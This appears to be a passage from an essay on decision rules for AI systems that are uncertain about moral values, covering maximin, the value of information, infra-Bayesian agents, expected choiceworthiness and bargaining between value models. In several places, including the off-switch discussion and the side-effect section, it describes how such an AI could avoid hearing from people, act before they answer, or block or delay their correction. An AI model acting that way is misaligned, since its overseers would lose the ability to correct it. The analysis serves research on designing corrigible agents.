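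An agent with a single credence in every proposition doesn't have this problem if it maximises expected utility and updates in the standard way. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers such an agent's expected utility. As Bradley and Steele (2016) explain in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, choosing without the evidence gives the highest of the options' average scores, while choosing afterwards gives the average of the highest scores, which can't be lower. The proof fails for agents with sets of credences, and evidence can make them do much worse. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), an agent knows the probability that Y is 1 but loses all information about Y when it observes a related variable X. Its best worst-case strategy is then to guess Y at random. If Y was almost certain to be 1, the agent would have done much better by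 ignoring X.

The coin example can apply to human values if Q is the proposition that a person's answer is accurate. Suppose an AI assistant knows that half its users like having their meetings rearranged automatically. Rearranging them is worth 3 for a user who likes it and −2 for one who doesn't. The assistant can ask, but people misread questions or give the answer they think is expected. If the chance of an accurate answer could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the numbers are the same as for the coin, and the assistant prefers not to ask.

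Less extreme doubts can have the same effect. If the chance of an accurate answer is between 0.55 and 0.95, the assistant will rearrange meetings only for users who say yes. This guarantees 0.5 × (0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 2) = 0.375, less than the 0.5 it gets without asking. An assistant certain that the chance was 0.55 would ignore the answer and lose nothing. The maximin assistant prefers to ask only if it is sure that people are right more than 60 per cent of the time.

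### Would the AI still defer to people?

This matters because some safety proposals rely on an AI having a reason to learn from people. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot has a reason to leave the switch working if it is uncertain how good its plan is and treats the human's decision to press the switch as evidence about the plan.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the argument with Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the average value is then 30, so asking is worth 18. Neth notes that this result assumes Rob maximises expected utility, is certain to update correctly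 and learns Alice's preferences perfectly. An AI that uses sets of credences, or gives special weight to worst cases, may choose not to learn.

Maximin doesn't always make Rob less deferential. If Alice never makes a mistake, asking has a worst case of 0 and booking has a worst case of −40, so Rob won't book without asking. If she has a 10 per cent chance of approving a hotel she would hate, asking has a worst case of −4, so Rob does nothing. Rob doesn't override her in either case. The meeting assistant's case is more worrying, because the AI can already justify acting and expects the answer to remove that justification. This gives it a reason to act before anyone speaks, or to stop people from telling it things.

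Economists disagree about whether avoiding information in this way is irrational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (*The ambiguity aversion literature*) count it among the consequences of ambiguity aversion that most economists would find absurd. Siniscalchi (*Two out of three ain't bad*) replies that it reflects basic trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unclear. Even if Siniscalchi is right, a designer who relies on people to correct an AI will not want the AI to have good reasons to avoid hearing from them.

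### Committing to a policy in advance

The simplest remedy is for the agent to choose a policy before it hears anything and then stick to it. Iskandar proves that information never has negative value under maximin if the agent can commit to policies that ignore the signal. Always betting, whatever the signal, is one such policy, and it restores the 0.5. If the agent has to respond differently to different signals, the guarantee can fall, as it does in Iskandar's example, from 0 to −0.5.

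But a committed agent has to take the coin bet even when its current credences give that bet a worst case of −1.5. An AI bound this firmly might also keep to its policy after its designers discover that they left a value model out of the plausible set.

Taylor found another difficulty in combining learning with her low-impact design. If the AI's set of initial observations, O, makes later evidence redundant, the AI can't learn anything about the utility function from that evidence. The more designers put into O to keep the AI's impact low, the less the AI can learn afterwards. Taylor saw no clear way around this without weakening the guarantee.

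### Changing the set or the rules

Another remedy is to choose a set of credences that never leads the agent to break its plans. Economists call such a set rectangular. It has to include every combination of credences about which message will arrive and credences about what is true given each message.

In the coin example, heads has a probability of 0.1 after "match" if Q is unlikely, and 0.1 after "no match" if Q is likely. A rectangular set must also include the combination in which heads has a probability of 0.1 after both messages, and therefore 0.1 overall. The bet then has a worst case of −1.5 from the start, so the agent refuses it and no longer objects to hearing the message. It has become consistent by discarding its knowledge that the coin is fair. In Taylor's example, with credences in v1 from 0.1 to 0.9, making the set rectangular lowers the guaranteed value of following one signal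 from 3.75 to 1.25, so the AI takes the compromise. A set that is rectangular for one sequence of questions may also not be rectangular for another.

A designer could instead change how the agent updates its credences. Gong and Meng show in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) that dilation depends on the updating rule, but other rules have their own troubling effects. One is contraction, the opposite of dilation, in which a probability becomes more precise whatever the agent learns.

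Bradley and Steele keep the standard updating rule and change how the agent chooses. Their preferred rule rejects an option only if another option dominates it across the whole set of credences. After either message about the coin, both betting and refusing are acceptable. The rule therefore permits paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it, and they report that no decision rule can do better. But their rule often leaves several options open, and an AI that used maximin to choose among them would face the original problem again.

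### Infra-Bayesian updating

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed largely by the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, changes what the agent remembers. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. Each hypothesis in their agent's set evaluates a policy by:

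a(f) = λ × E[f] + b

Here f is the total reward, E[f] is its expected value under that hypothesis, λ is the weight on the possibilities not yet ruled out, and b is an offset. When an observation rules out some possibilities, an ordinary agent ignores them from then on, but an infra-Bayesian agent adds the reward it would have expected from them to b. It then chooses a policy by maximin over the hypotheses.

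The coin example shows what the offset does. Suppose the agent planned to bet after either message and has just heard "match". The table omits a final rescaling, which doesn't affect the choice.

| | If Q has probability 0.1 | If Q has probability 0.9 | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of betting after "match" | −0.75 | 1.25 | |
| Offset from betting after "no match" | 1.25 | −0.75 | |
| Total if the agent bets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
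| Total if the agent refuses | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The agent bets, as it had planned, and has no reason to avoid the message. But it gives weight to rewards from a message it now knows it didn't receive, which is the kind of trade between actual and non-existent worlds that Taylor's O was meant to prevent.

### How the agent performed

Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown chances of a reward. In four ordinary two-armed problems, they gave it a single hypothesis with the same possibilities and credences that a standard Bayesian agent had. The two agents behaved identically, as the theory predicts.

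At every step of another problem, an unknown and possibly hostile process reset each arm's chance of giving a reward, to between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It had a lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. This is a weak comparison, because a Bayesian agent that treated all permitted combinations as equally likely would also have pulled the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also never learns in this problem, however often the first arm gives a reward.

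The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible 1 behind. The agent left the 1 behind when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 per cent, which is the best policy. It was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn here either.

The trap bandit is the best test of learning. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, pulling the 0.7 arm can also lose the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary credences about the arms but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. The two Bayesian agents also had credences about whether the world was safe or risky. The greedy one took the action with the highest expected reward. The other used Thompson sampling,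 drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current credences and acting as if it were true.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Credence in risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960.0 |
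| 99% | Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents that gave a risky world a 1 per cent chance when the true chance was 99 per cent. It did no better than a greedy agent with the right credence. When nearly all the worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times the greedy agent's.

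That regret of 39.6 equals the regret from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The agent learned which arm gave the higher reward, then avoided it in case it was the trap. But the worse arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it could never show that the world was safe. An AI that avoided every action a pessimistic value model rated as bad could get stuck in the same way if only those actions would produce evidence against the model.

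None of these experiments tested an agent that was uncertain about values or that asked people questions. The problems were also very small, and Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work. The experiments show that an agent can carry out infra-Bayesian updates, but not yet that it can use them to learn what people want.

### The value of moral information

The problems so far have come from evidence about facts, such as coins and people's answers. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, finds a separate problem with learning which normative theory (theory of how one ought to choose) is right.

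Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her, or gamble it on a fair coin toss for a mug worth 96. She thinks expected utility theory and a risk-averse theory are equally likely to be correct. The risk-averse theory is Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, with the chances of improvement squared. An oracle offers to tell Rita which theory is correct. Once told, she would gamble if it is expected utility theory and keep the sticker if it is the risk-averse theory.

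| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Average of the two | Average, scoring each theory only where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Asking the oracle is worse than gambling under both theories, and it comes last on expected choiceworthiness, the average of an option's values under the two theories. It ranks so low because its value under each theory depends partly on what Rita would do if that theory were false. For example, asking has a lower value under expected utility theory because Rita might learn that the risk-averse theory is correct and pass up a good gamble.

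Russell's solution uses each theory's evaluation only for the cases in which that theory is correct. Asking then scores 48 under expected utility theory and 32 under the risk-averse one, and ranks first with an average of 40. Under maximin, asking only ties with passing even with this correction, because the lowest score for each is 32. Rita may ask but has no reason to. The river AI was in the same position with its infallible adviser.

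The correction also has a drawback. In Russell's second example, Rico can pass and get 23 for certain, or take a gamble that yields 23 if expected utility theory is correct. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the gamble's outcome depends on two coins. It yields 32 if the first lands tails. If the first lands heads, it yields 96 or 0, depending on the second.

Before either toss, the gamble is worth 22 under the risk-averse theory, so Rico should pass. Once he sees the first coin, the gamble is worth 24 if it landed heads and 32 if it landed tails, so he should gamble either way. Because Rico can foresee this, he should refuse to look at the coin, even though looking is free.

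Russell concludes that someone who thinks risk aversion might be rational can't always value both moral and empirical information, and he doesn't know which to give up. A designer could avoid the conflict by excluding risk-averse theories from the plausible set, but that would settle in advance a question the AI was supposed to be unsure about.

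## Does maximising expected value serve an uncertain AI better?

An AI that gives each value model a single credence and maximises expected choiceworthiness avoids much of the trouble that maximin agents have with evidence. It has no reason to refuse free information unless some of its value models are themselves averse to risk. In the river example, it builds the large dam and accepts a 2 per cent chance of doing something gravely wrong. Defenders of the rule have to show that a reasonable agent would accept that chance.

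### One rule for facts and values

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an agent should treat doubt about values like any other doubt. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the thousandth digit of pi is a 7. The digit could not have been different, and presumably neither could a true moral principle, but someone who hasn't worked out the digit should still pay up to 10 cents for the bet. Averaging over the possibilities therefore makes sense even when the uncertainty is about a necessary truth.

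MacAskill and colleagues also imagine someone who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person, but unsure whether chickens count as persons in the moral sense. She could be unsure what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or which experiences make something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. They think this would be bizarre.

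*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes a lottery winner choosing between giving the money to family and giving it to a malaria charity. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in a moral theory that rates family at 60 and the charity at 40, and a credence of 0.4 in one that rates family at 10 and the charity at 1,000. The expected choiceworthiness is 40 for family and 424 for the charity. The charity comes out ahead even though the theory favouring it is less probable, because that theory sets the two options much further apart. People similarly wear seat belts because a crash, though unlikely, could do great harm.

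This analogy shows only that the same rule should apply to doubt about facts and doubt about values. MacAskill and colleagues say that if Buchak's risk-weighted theory is right for facts, it is right for values too. They also accept that an agent with imprecise credences would need a different rule. A designer who thinks the 0.02 credence on Nature is a guess could therefore accept the analogy and still judge options by their worst case across a set of credences.

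### A coin toss that should make no difference

The independence axiom, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had to weaken, is a more direct argument against maximin. Mixing two options with the same third one should not change which of them is better. Suppose a fair coin decides what the river AI does next. If it lands heads, the AI restores a wetland, which scores 0 under Welfare, 0 under Consent and 20 under Nature. If it lands tails, the AI chooses between repair and the small dam. Before the toss, its plans have these average scores:

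| Plan | Welfare | Consent | Nature | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland if heads, repair if tails | 5 | 2.5 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Wetland if heads, small dam if tails | 30 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Before the toss, maximin selects the plan with the small dam. If the coin lands tails, the wetland is ruled out and maximin switches to repair, whose worst case is 2, compared with −5 for the small dam. An AI that foresaw this switch would give up some value to commit itself to the original plan. Expected choiceworthiness favours the small dam both before the toss (21.95 to 4.17) and after it (43.5 to 7.94).

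The AI never builds the dam and restores the wetland together, so a defender of maximin can't argue that the wetland compensates for the harm the dam does under Nature.

Independence is one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a closely related principle, the sure-thing principle, under which you ought to choose A if you ought to choose it both supposing some event happens and supposing it doesn't. An agent that satisfies the full set of axioms acts as if it maximises the average of some utility function. But that function need not equal choiceworthiness, since it can rise more slowly as choiceworthiness increases.

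For example, the AI could replace each score x with −e^(−kx), the curve used earlier for prioritarianism, and average the results, weighted by credence. It would then build the large dam if k is below about 0.02, build the small dam if k is between 0.02 and 0.33, and repair the old works if k is higher. Independence therefore rules out maximin but still allows the AI to be very cautious.

### Harsanyi's theorem

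In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem that rules out this curved average as well. It was originally about people, and has essentially three premises:

- **Expected utility:** each person's preferences between risky options satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so does society's ranking.
- **Ex ante Pareto:** if one option is better for every person, taking the uncertainty into account, society should choose it.
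- **Impartiality:** it makes no difference which person is which.

The first two premises imply that society's ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and impartiality makes the weights equal. The result is a form of utilitarianism for a fixed population.

When value models replace people, maximin fails the first premise, as the coin toss showed, and the curved average fails the Pareto premise. Suppose a gamble gives every model a score of 30 or −10 with equal probability, while a safe option gives every model 9. The gamble averages 10, so it ranks higher under every model, yet an AI with a k of 0.1 would refuse it. The AI could avoid this by averaging each model's scores before applying the curve, but it would then violate independence again.

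Unanimity is at least as persuasive for value models as for people, because the AI believes that one of the models is right. But the theorem does not determine the weights. Impartiality would give Welfare and Nature equal weight, and the AI would build the small dam. A designer who prefers weights of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 needs a separate argument for them. The theorem also assumes that each model ranks gambles by their average score, but a risk-averse moral theory would not.

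### Does the long run favour expected value?

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, offers an argument to people who think some aversion to risk is reasonable. Suppose a disease has infected 1,000 people. A health official can save 400 of them for certain, or take an even chance of saving everyone or no one. Many people would choose to save the 400. But if officials faced 100 such outbreaks and always took the gamble, they would save 50,000 people on average instead of 40,000, and would have about a 97 per cent chance of saving more than 40,000.

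The decisions need not be identical. As their number n grows, the expected total advantage of the higher-value options grows in proportion to n, while the spread of outcomes grows only in proportion to √n. Zhao uses this to argue that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always maximising expected value, provided that the risks are independent, no single decision has stakes that swamp the rest, and the chooser's dislike of losses does not grow exponentially with their size. The last condition excludes very few people. It would exclude someone who would rather lose $50 for certain than take a one in 10^30 chance of losing $100, and maximin is even more risk-averse than that.

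It doesn't follow that anyone should gamble today. Someone who judges each decision separately will play safe in the last one. Foreseeing this, they will play safe in the one before, and so on back to the first. They end up with a series of choices they like less than the alternative. Zhao answers that people should adopt the best long-term plan and stick to it, or follow the rule that would be best for everyone to follow. He concedes that someone with few decisions left may have no such reason to gamble.

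This argument seems to fit an AI that manages many rivers if its doubts are about facts such as local rainfall. But Zhao sets aside options that violate moral constraints, including constraints on exposing people to harm, and the large dam might be one of these options under Consent. He also says that the argument does not extend to moral uncertainty, because the true moral theory is the same on every occasion.

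Suppose, using the river figures, that the AI builds 100 large dams. In the second row below, each dam's score is independent of the others, with a 60 per cent chance of 100, a 38 per cent chance of 10 and a 2 per cent chance of −50. In the third row, the same value model is right about every dam, so all 100 get the same score.

| | Average score per dam | Standard deviation per dam | Chance of a negative total |
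|---|---|---|---|
| One dam | 62.8 | 46.3 | 2% |
| 100 dams, separate doubts | 62.8 | 4.6 | Practically zero |
| 100 dams, one shared doubt | 62.8 | 46.3 | 2% |

Repeating the decision removes nearly all the risk if each decision depends on a separate doubt, but none of it if they all depend on the same one. Some moral doubts may be separate, since one decision could depend on the moral status of fish and another on what we owe to future people. If the 100 decisions depended on ten unrelated moral questions, with ten decisions for each, the deviation would fall to about 14.6. But a doubt about whether anything besides welfare matters would affect almost everything the AI did.

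This takes away the best argument for persuading a cautious designer to maximise expected choiceworthiness. It doesn't refute the approach, because an agent that is neutral about risk in one decision will be neutral about it in a hundred. The analogy between facts and values also still holds, since doubts about facts can be shared across decisions too. If all the dams relied on the same faulty rainfall model, they might all fail together.

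### Caution without pessimism

An AI that maximises expected value can still be cautious if it expects to learn more. Suppose the river AI will find out in a year which value model is right. Any dam it builds is permanent, but repairing the works leaves both dams possible. Assume the benefits and harms arrive evenly over the years, and the AI discounts each year by 5 per cent. Building the large dam now is worth 62.8. Repairing the works and then following the right model is worth 0.05 × 7.94 + 0.95 × 67.64, or about 64.7. The AI therefore repairs the works, as it would under maximin, but only until it learns which model is right. If it had to wait two years to find out, it would build the large dam immediately.

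Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, an agent doesn't know its true reward function until a human reveals it at some step t. Until then the agent cannot tell the possible reward functions apart, so only their average affects the reward it expects. Afterwards it does as well as it can under the true one. The value of the policy it follows while waiting is:

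(1 − γ) × E[Σ γ^i × R̄(s_i)] + E[γ^(t+1) × POWER(s_t)]

The sum runs from step 0 to step t, s_i is the state at step i, γ is the discount factor, and R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by probability. POWER(s) measures how well the agent could do from state s onwards if it knew its reward function, averaged over all the possible reward functions. The first part of the formula is average reward, and the second is the agent's remaining ability to pursue many goals.

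If the human has a fixed chance p of revealing their values at each step, the agent can treat this as an ordinary planning problem. Its reward in each state becomes (1 − p) times the average reward plus p times the average best return from that state, and it multiplies its discount factor by 1 − p. With a higher p, the agent gives more weight to keeping its options open.

The effect disappears if the agent never expects to learn the answer, because its best option is then to maximise average reward. It also disappears if every state leaves the agent equally able to pursue its possible goals, or if the agent cares only about the present. In the river example, no observation distinguishes Welfare from Nature, so the effect would occur only if the AI expected to learn the answer from moral argument or people's instructions.

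Even then, this kind of caution gives an improbable model little protection. The right answer is worth 4.84 points to the river AI, but 3.8 of those come from choosing better if Consent is right, and only 1.04 from sparing the river if Nature is right.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two small grid worlds by comparing an ordinary agent with one penalised for changing its ability to pursue 20 random goals. Both agents had to switch to a new reward function after ten steps. Across 1,000 random reward functions, the penalised agent did better 78 per cent of the time in a world where it could push a box irreversibly into a corner. It did better only 49 per cent of the time in a world where it could bump into a moving person, and the researchers don't know why. The tests support an expected-value agent only indirectly, because the penalty came from an earlier method and not from the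 theorem.

They also warn that such an agent might prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present goal. The theorem avoids this danger by assuming that the agent's actions can't affect when the human reveals the answer. A real AI might be able to delay or influence the answer.

How cautious the agent is also depends on how it forms its credences. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. If an AI is confident that both her words and her habits reveal her true preferences, the usual way of combining evidence fails, because every possible preference is very unlikely given one of the two. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the AI should consider a wider range of possibilities and learn more before taking any action that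 would close them off, whereas an AI that wrongly settled on cake would see no reason to wait.

### What the average depends on

Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires a common unit for the models' scores as well as a credence in each model. If the designer multiplies Nature's scores by 1,000, repair ranks first, and a model with a credence of 2 per cent determines the decision. Szabo and colleagues proved that this problem, known as fanaticism, can occur under this rule.

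Public decisions raise the same problem. van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, considers a government choosing a lockdown policy during a pandemic:

| Option | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

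A full lockdown wins, but if the government doubled the libertarian scores, having no lockdown would win by 38 to 31. Van de Poel doubts that anyone can compare scores across moral theories in this way. He also objects that the rule prevents a government from giving the people affected the moral reasons for its decision, which it owes them.

One reply, suggested by MacAskill and colleagues, is that we can sometimes estimate the stakes by intuition. They discuss Peter Singer's view that refusing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Most people would agree that someone well off should pay $3,200 to save the child, and perhaps even to give the child a one in ten chance of survival. If it is right to pay for the one in ten chance, a 10 per cent credence in Singer's view is enough to make giving the better choice. The intuition is much weaker for a one in a hundred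 chance. A designer could similarly ask what chance of wrecking a river would justify giving up the power from a dam, though people would probably disagree about the answer.

Another reply is to divide credence between different ways of scaling the theories. MacAskill and colleagues use this against a theory with a credence of 1 per cent that treats lying as infinitely worse than letting someone die. Utilitarianism could be scaled to agree with this theory about either the value of saving a life or the wrongness of lying. If the two agree about the wrongness of lying, saving lives has infinite importance under utilitarianism, so an agent with even a small credence in that scale should lie to save lives.

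This reply works less well when the scales are finite. Suppose the designer thinks Nature's unit is equally likely to be 1,000 times or one-thousandth the size of the unit that Welfare and Consent share. If the designer keeps the shared unit fixed, Nature's average multiplier is about 500 and the AI repairs the works. If the designer keeps Nature's unit fixed, the average multiplier for Welfare and Consent is about 500 and the AI builds the large dam. The designer's beliefs are the same in both cases, so even after dividing credence between scales, the designer still has to choose which unit to keep fixed.

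Makins proposes replacing each theory's score for an option with how much the agent would want that option if the theory were true. This would cover moral codes that have no numerical scores, like the Ten Commandments, and would put all theories on the agent's own scale. For an AI, however, the wants would have to come from its designer or its users, and one person's wants would then determine how much is at stake under every theory.

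### Reckless gambles

Even with perfect units, maximising expected choiceworthiness can mean taking large gambles. In one of Zhao's examples, a game-show contestant has won $50,000 for a charity that could put every extra dollar to equally good use. The contestant can stop, or risk it all on a 10 per cent chance of winning $1 million. The gamble is worth $100,000 on average, so maximising requires taking it, although many people would see nothing wrong with stopping.

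Chelsea Rosenthal, whom Zhao quotes, makes this objection about moral uncertainty in particular. One act might be either extremely good or horrific, and another either mildly good or mildly bad. If their expected values are equal, the rule treats the two acts as equivalent, but Rosenthal thinks it is sometimes reprehensible to risk a moral catastrophe. Zhao's reply about the long run applies to the contestant, whose gamble is one of many independent ones, but not to an AI that makes the same moral bet on every river.

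A bolder reply is that some extreme gambles are worth taking. Suppose one option gives a benefit of 1 to one person chosen at random from a million. A second option has a one-in-a-million chance of giving all million people slightly more than 1, and otherwise does nothing. The second option is better in expectation for each person, so ex ante Pareto favours it, even though it will almost certainly help nobody. Anyone who rejects the gamble must give up either ex ante Pareto or another premise that is about equally plausible, such as the claim that it makes no difference who receives the single benefit. Harsanyi's theorem also needs ex ante Pareto.

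An upper limit on utility would block the most extreme gambles, but near the limit the agent would turn down huge improvements to avoid a slight extra risk. Ignoring small probabilities requires an arbitrary threshold, and many small risks can add up to a large one, which is a serious problem for an AI that repeats its decisions thousands of times.

### Where do the credences come from?

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose adjusting credences in moral theories to suit the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of insulin. The country is under blockade, so the insulin might save many lives, but only if the blockade lasts. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology.

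The robot has too little time and computing power to predict the blockade reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1, but only for the left-hand room. This gives credences of 0.06 and 0.4, which become about 0.13 and 0.87 when rescaled to add up to one. The credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 for the right-hand room, where the consequences are clear. An alternative formula, which caps utilitarianism's credence at 0.1 before rescaling, gives 0.2 and 0.8 for the left-hand room.

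A similar adjustment would change the river AI's choice. If the designer distrusted the forecasts for the large dam and multiplied the credence in Welfare by 0.1 for that option alone, the dam's expected choiceworthiness would fall from 62.8 to about 19, and the AI would build the small dam instead. Any multiplier below about 0.43 would have this effect.

Szabo and Modgil prove that such adjustments can violate the weak Pareto principle. In another version of the example, the left-hand room scores 1 and the right-hand room 0 under one form of utilitarianism, and they score 4 and 3 under a second. The left-hand room is better under both. But the robot's credences in the two forms are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left-hand room, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right-hand room. The weighted averages are therefore 2.2 for the left and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right.

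Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not necessarily a fault.

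The comparison is not a strong defence. The women and men at Berkeley applied to different departments, but the robot is choosing between two rooms in a single situation, and whether utilitarianism is true doesn't depend on which room it enters. Its doubt about the blockade is about facts, so it could instead lower the insulin's utilitarian score to reflect the chance that the blockade will end, and keep the same credences for both rooms. This would account for the poor forecast without violating Pareto, a premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

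Szabo and Modgil also use credences to represent the share of people who support each theory, and the case for averaging doesn't apply to these credences. Ten cents is a fair price for the bet on pi because the bettor has a 0.1 probability of winning, but a theory's popularity is not its probability of being right. A designer who takes credences from a survey could defend the average as a fair compromise, but would need an argument about fairness between people.

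## Is bargaining between value models a better compromise?

The option with the best average score can be far worse than doing nothing under one value model. For example, an AI that maximises expected choiceworthiness builds the large dam, which scores −50 under Nature. People who disagree often bargain instead, and nobody has to accept a deal that is worse for them than no deal. Several philosophers have proposed treating moral theories as if they were the parties to such a bargain. This metaphor leads to precise rules, including maximin.

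### The river bargain

The mathematician John Nash published the standard solution to the bargaining problem in 1950. It measures each party's gain over the disagreement point, which is what that party gets if the talks fail, and picks the deal with the largest product of gains. This favours even deals, since gains of 4 and 4 multiply to 16, while gains of 2 and 6 multiply to 12.

Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) list in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*:

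- Rescaling one party's scores doesn't change the deal.
- No other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties with the same scores and the same fallback get the same result.
- Removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt relax the third condition so that credences can serve as bargaining weights. Their AI chooses the option a that maximises:

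Π (v(a) − d(v))^p(v)

The product runs over the value models v, where d(v) is v's score at the disagreement point and p(v) is the credence in v. The AI considers only options that leave no model below its disagreement score. Splitting Consent into 38 near-copies with a credence of 0.01 each makes no difference, because multiplying 38 factors of x^0.01 gives x^0.38.

Suppose the disagreement point is doing nothing, which scores zero under every model. Only repairing the old works scores above zero under every model, so the AI chooses that, as it would under maximin.

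Lotteries allow a different deal. If the AI builds the small dam with probability q and otherwise repairs the works, it has to maximise:

(10 + 50q)^0.60 × (5 + 15q)^0.38 × (2 − 7q)^0.02

The best q is about 0.275, which gives average scores of 23.8 under Welfare, 9.1 under Consent and 0.07 under Nature. With equal weights instead of credences, the best q falls to about 0.11 and Nature's average rises to 1.26.

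However, the lottery improves the score under Nature only on average. If the lottery selects the dam, the AI builds it and the score under Nature is −5. An AI with a hundred such rivers would build 27 or 28 dams and repair the works on the others, so the actual average score would be close to the expected one. With one river, the guarantee covers only the expected score before the draw.

### Maximin as a bargaining rule

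The economist Ehud Kalai described a different solution in 1977, known as the egalitarian solution. It raises every party's gain equally from zero until no available option can give everyone more. The final level is the largest gain the AI can guarantee to the worst-served party. Maximin with doing nothing set to zero maximises the same guaranteed gain, so it is already a bargaining rule. On the river that level is 2, and the AI reaches it by repairing the works.

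*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) places the weighted sum, the Nash product and maximin on a single scale of aversion to inequality. In the usual form of this scale, the AI maximises the sum of p × g^(1−α) / (1−α), where g is a model's gain, p is the AI's credence in that model, and α is the degree of aversion to inequality. An α of 0 gives the expected gain, the limit at 1 gives the Nash product, and the limit as α grows gives maximin. In the river example, the chance of the small dam falls from 27.5 per cent at an α of 1 to 16 per cent at 2 and 7 per cent at 3. At 5, the AI always repairs the works.

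Kalai's solution depends on the unit in which each model measures value, as Kaczmarek and colleagues note, while Nash's doesn't. A third rule, named after Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, avoids this dependence by giving each model the same fraction of the most it could gain. Under this rule, the AI would build the small dam about 11 per cent of the time.

With doing nothing as the fallback, the Nash and egalitarian solutions both give an improbable model a veto, because credence affects how the models share the gains but not which of them can block a deal. If the credence in Nature falls to one in a million, the Nash solution still never builds the large dam, and it can build the small dam at most two-sevenths of the time because building it more often would push Nature's average score below zero. If the credence falls to exactly zero, the solution switches to building the large dam 64 per cent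 of the time and the small dam 36 per cent.

### What happens if there is no deal?

When a union and a company fail to agree, the disagreement point is whatever actually happens next, such as a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that no such fact exists for moral theories, so the designer has to choose the disagreement point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes a similar point about machine learning with several objectives, where designers need a fallback for each agent but usually leave it implicit.

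As alternatives to doing nothing, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest a fallback that gives each theory its lowest available score, or a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals its credence. The table shows how each fallback affects the river decision when the AI can use lotteries.

| Disagreement point | Nash solution | Maximin applied to gains |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Repair 72.5%, small dam 27.5% | Repair |
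| Each model's lowest available score | Large dam 52%, small dam 48% | Small dam |
| Lottery to dictate the choice | Large dam 60%, small dam 40% | Large dam 59%, small dam 41% |

The fallback matters much more here than the choice between Nash and maximin. In the last row, failure to agree means a 60 per cent chance of the large dam, which gives Nature an average of about −32, so Nature's veto blocks only results worse than that.

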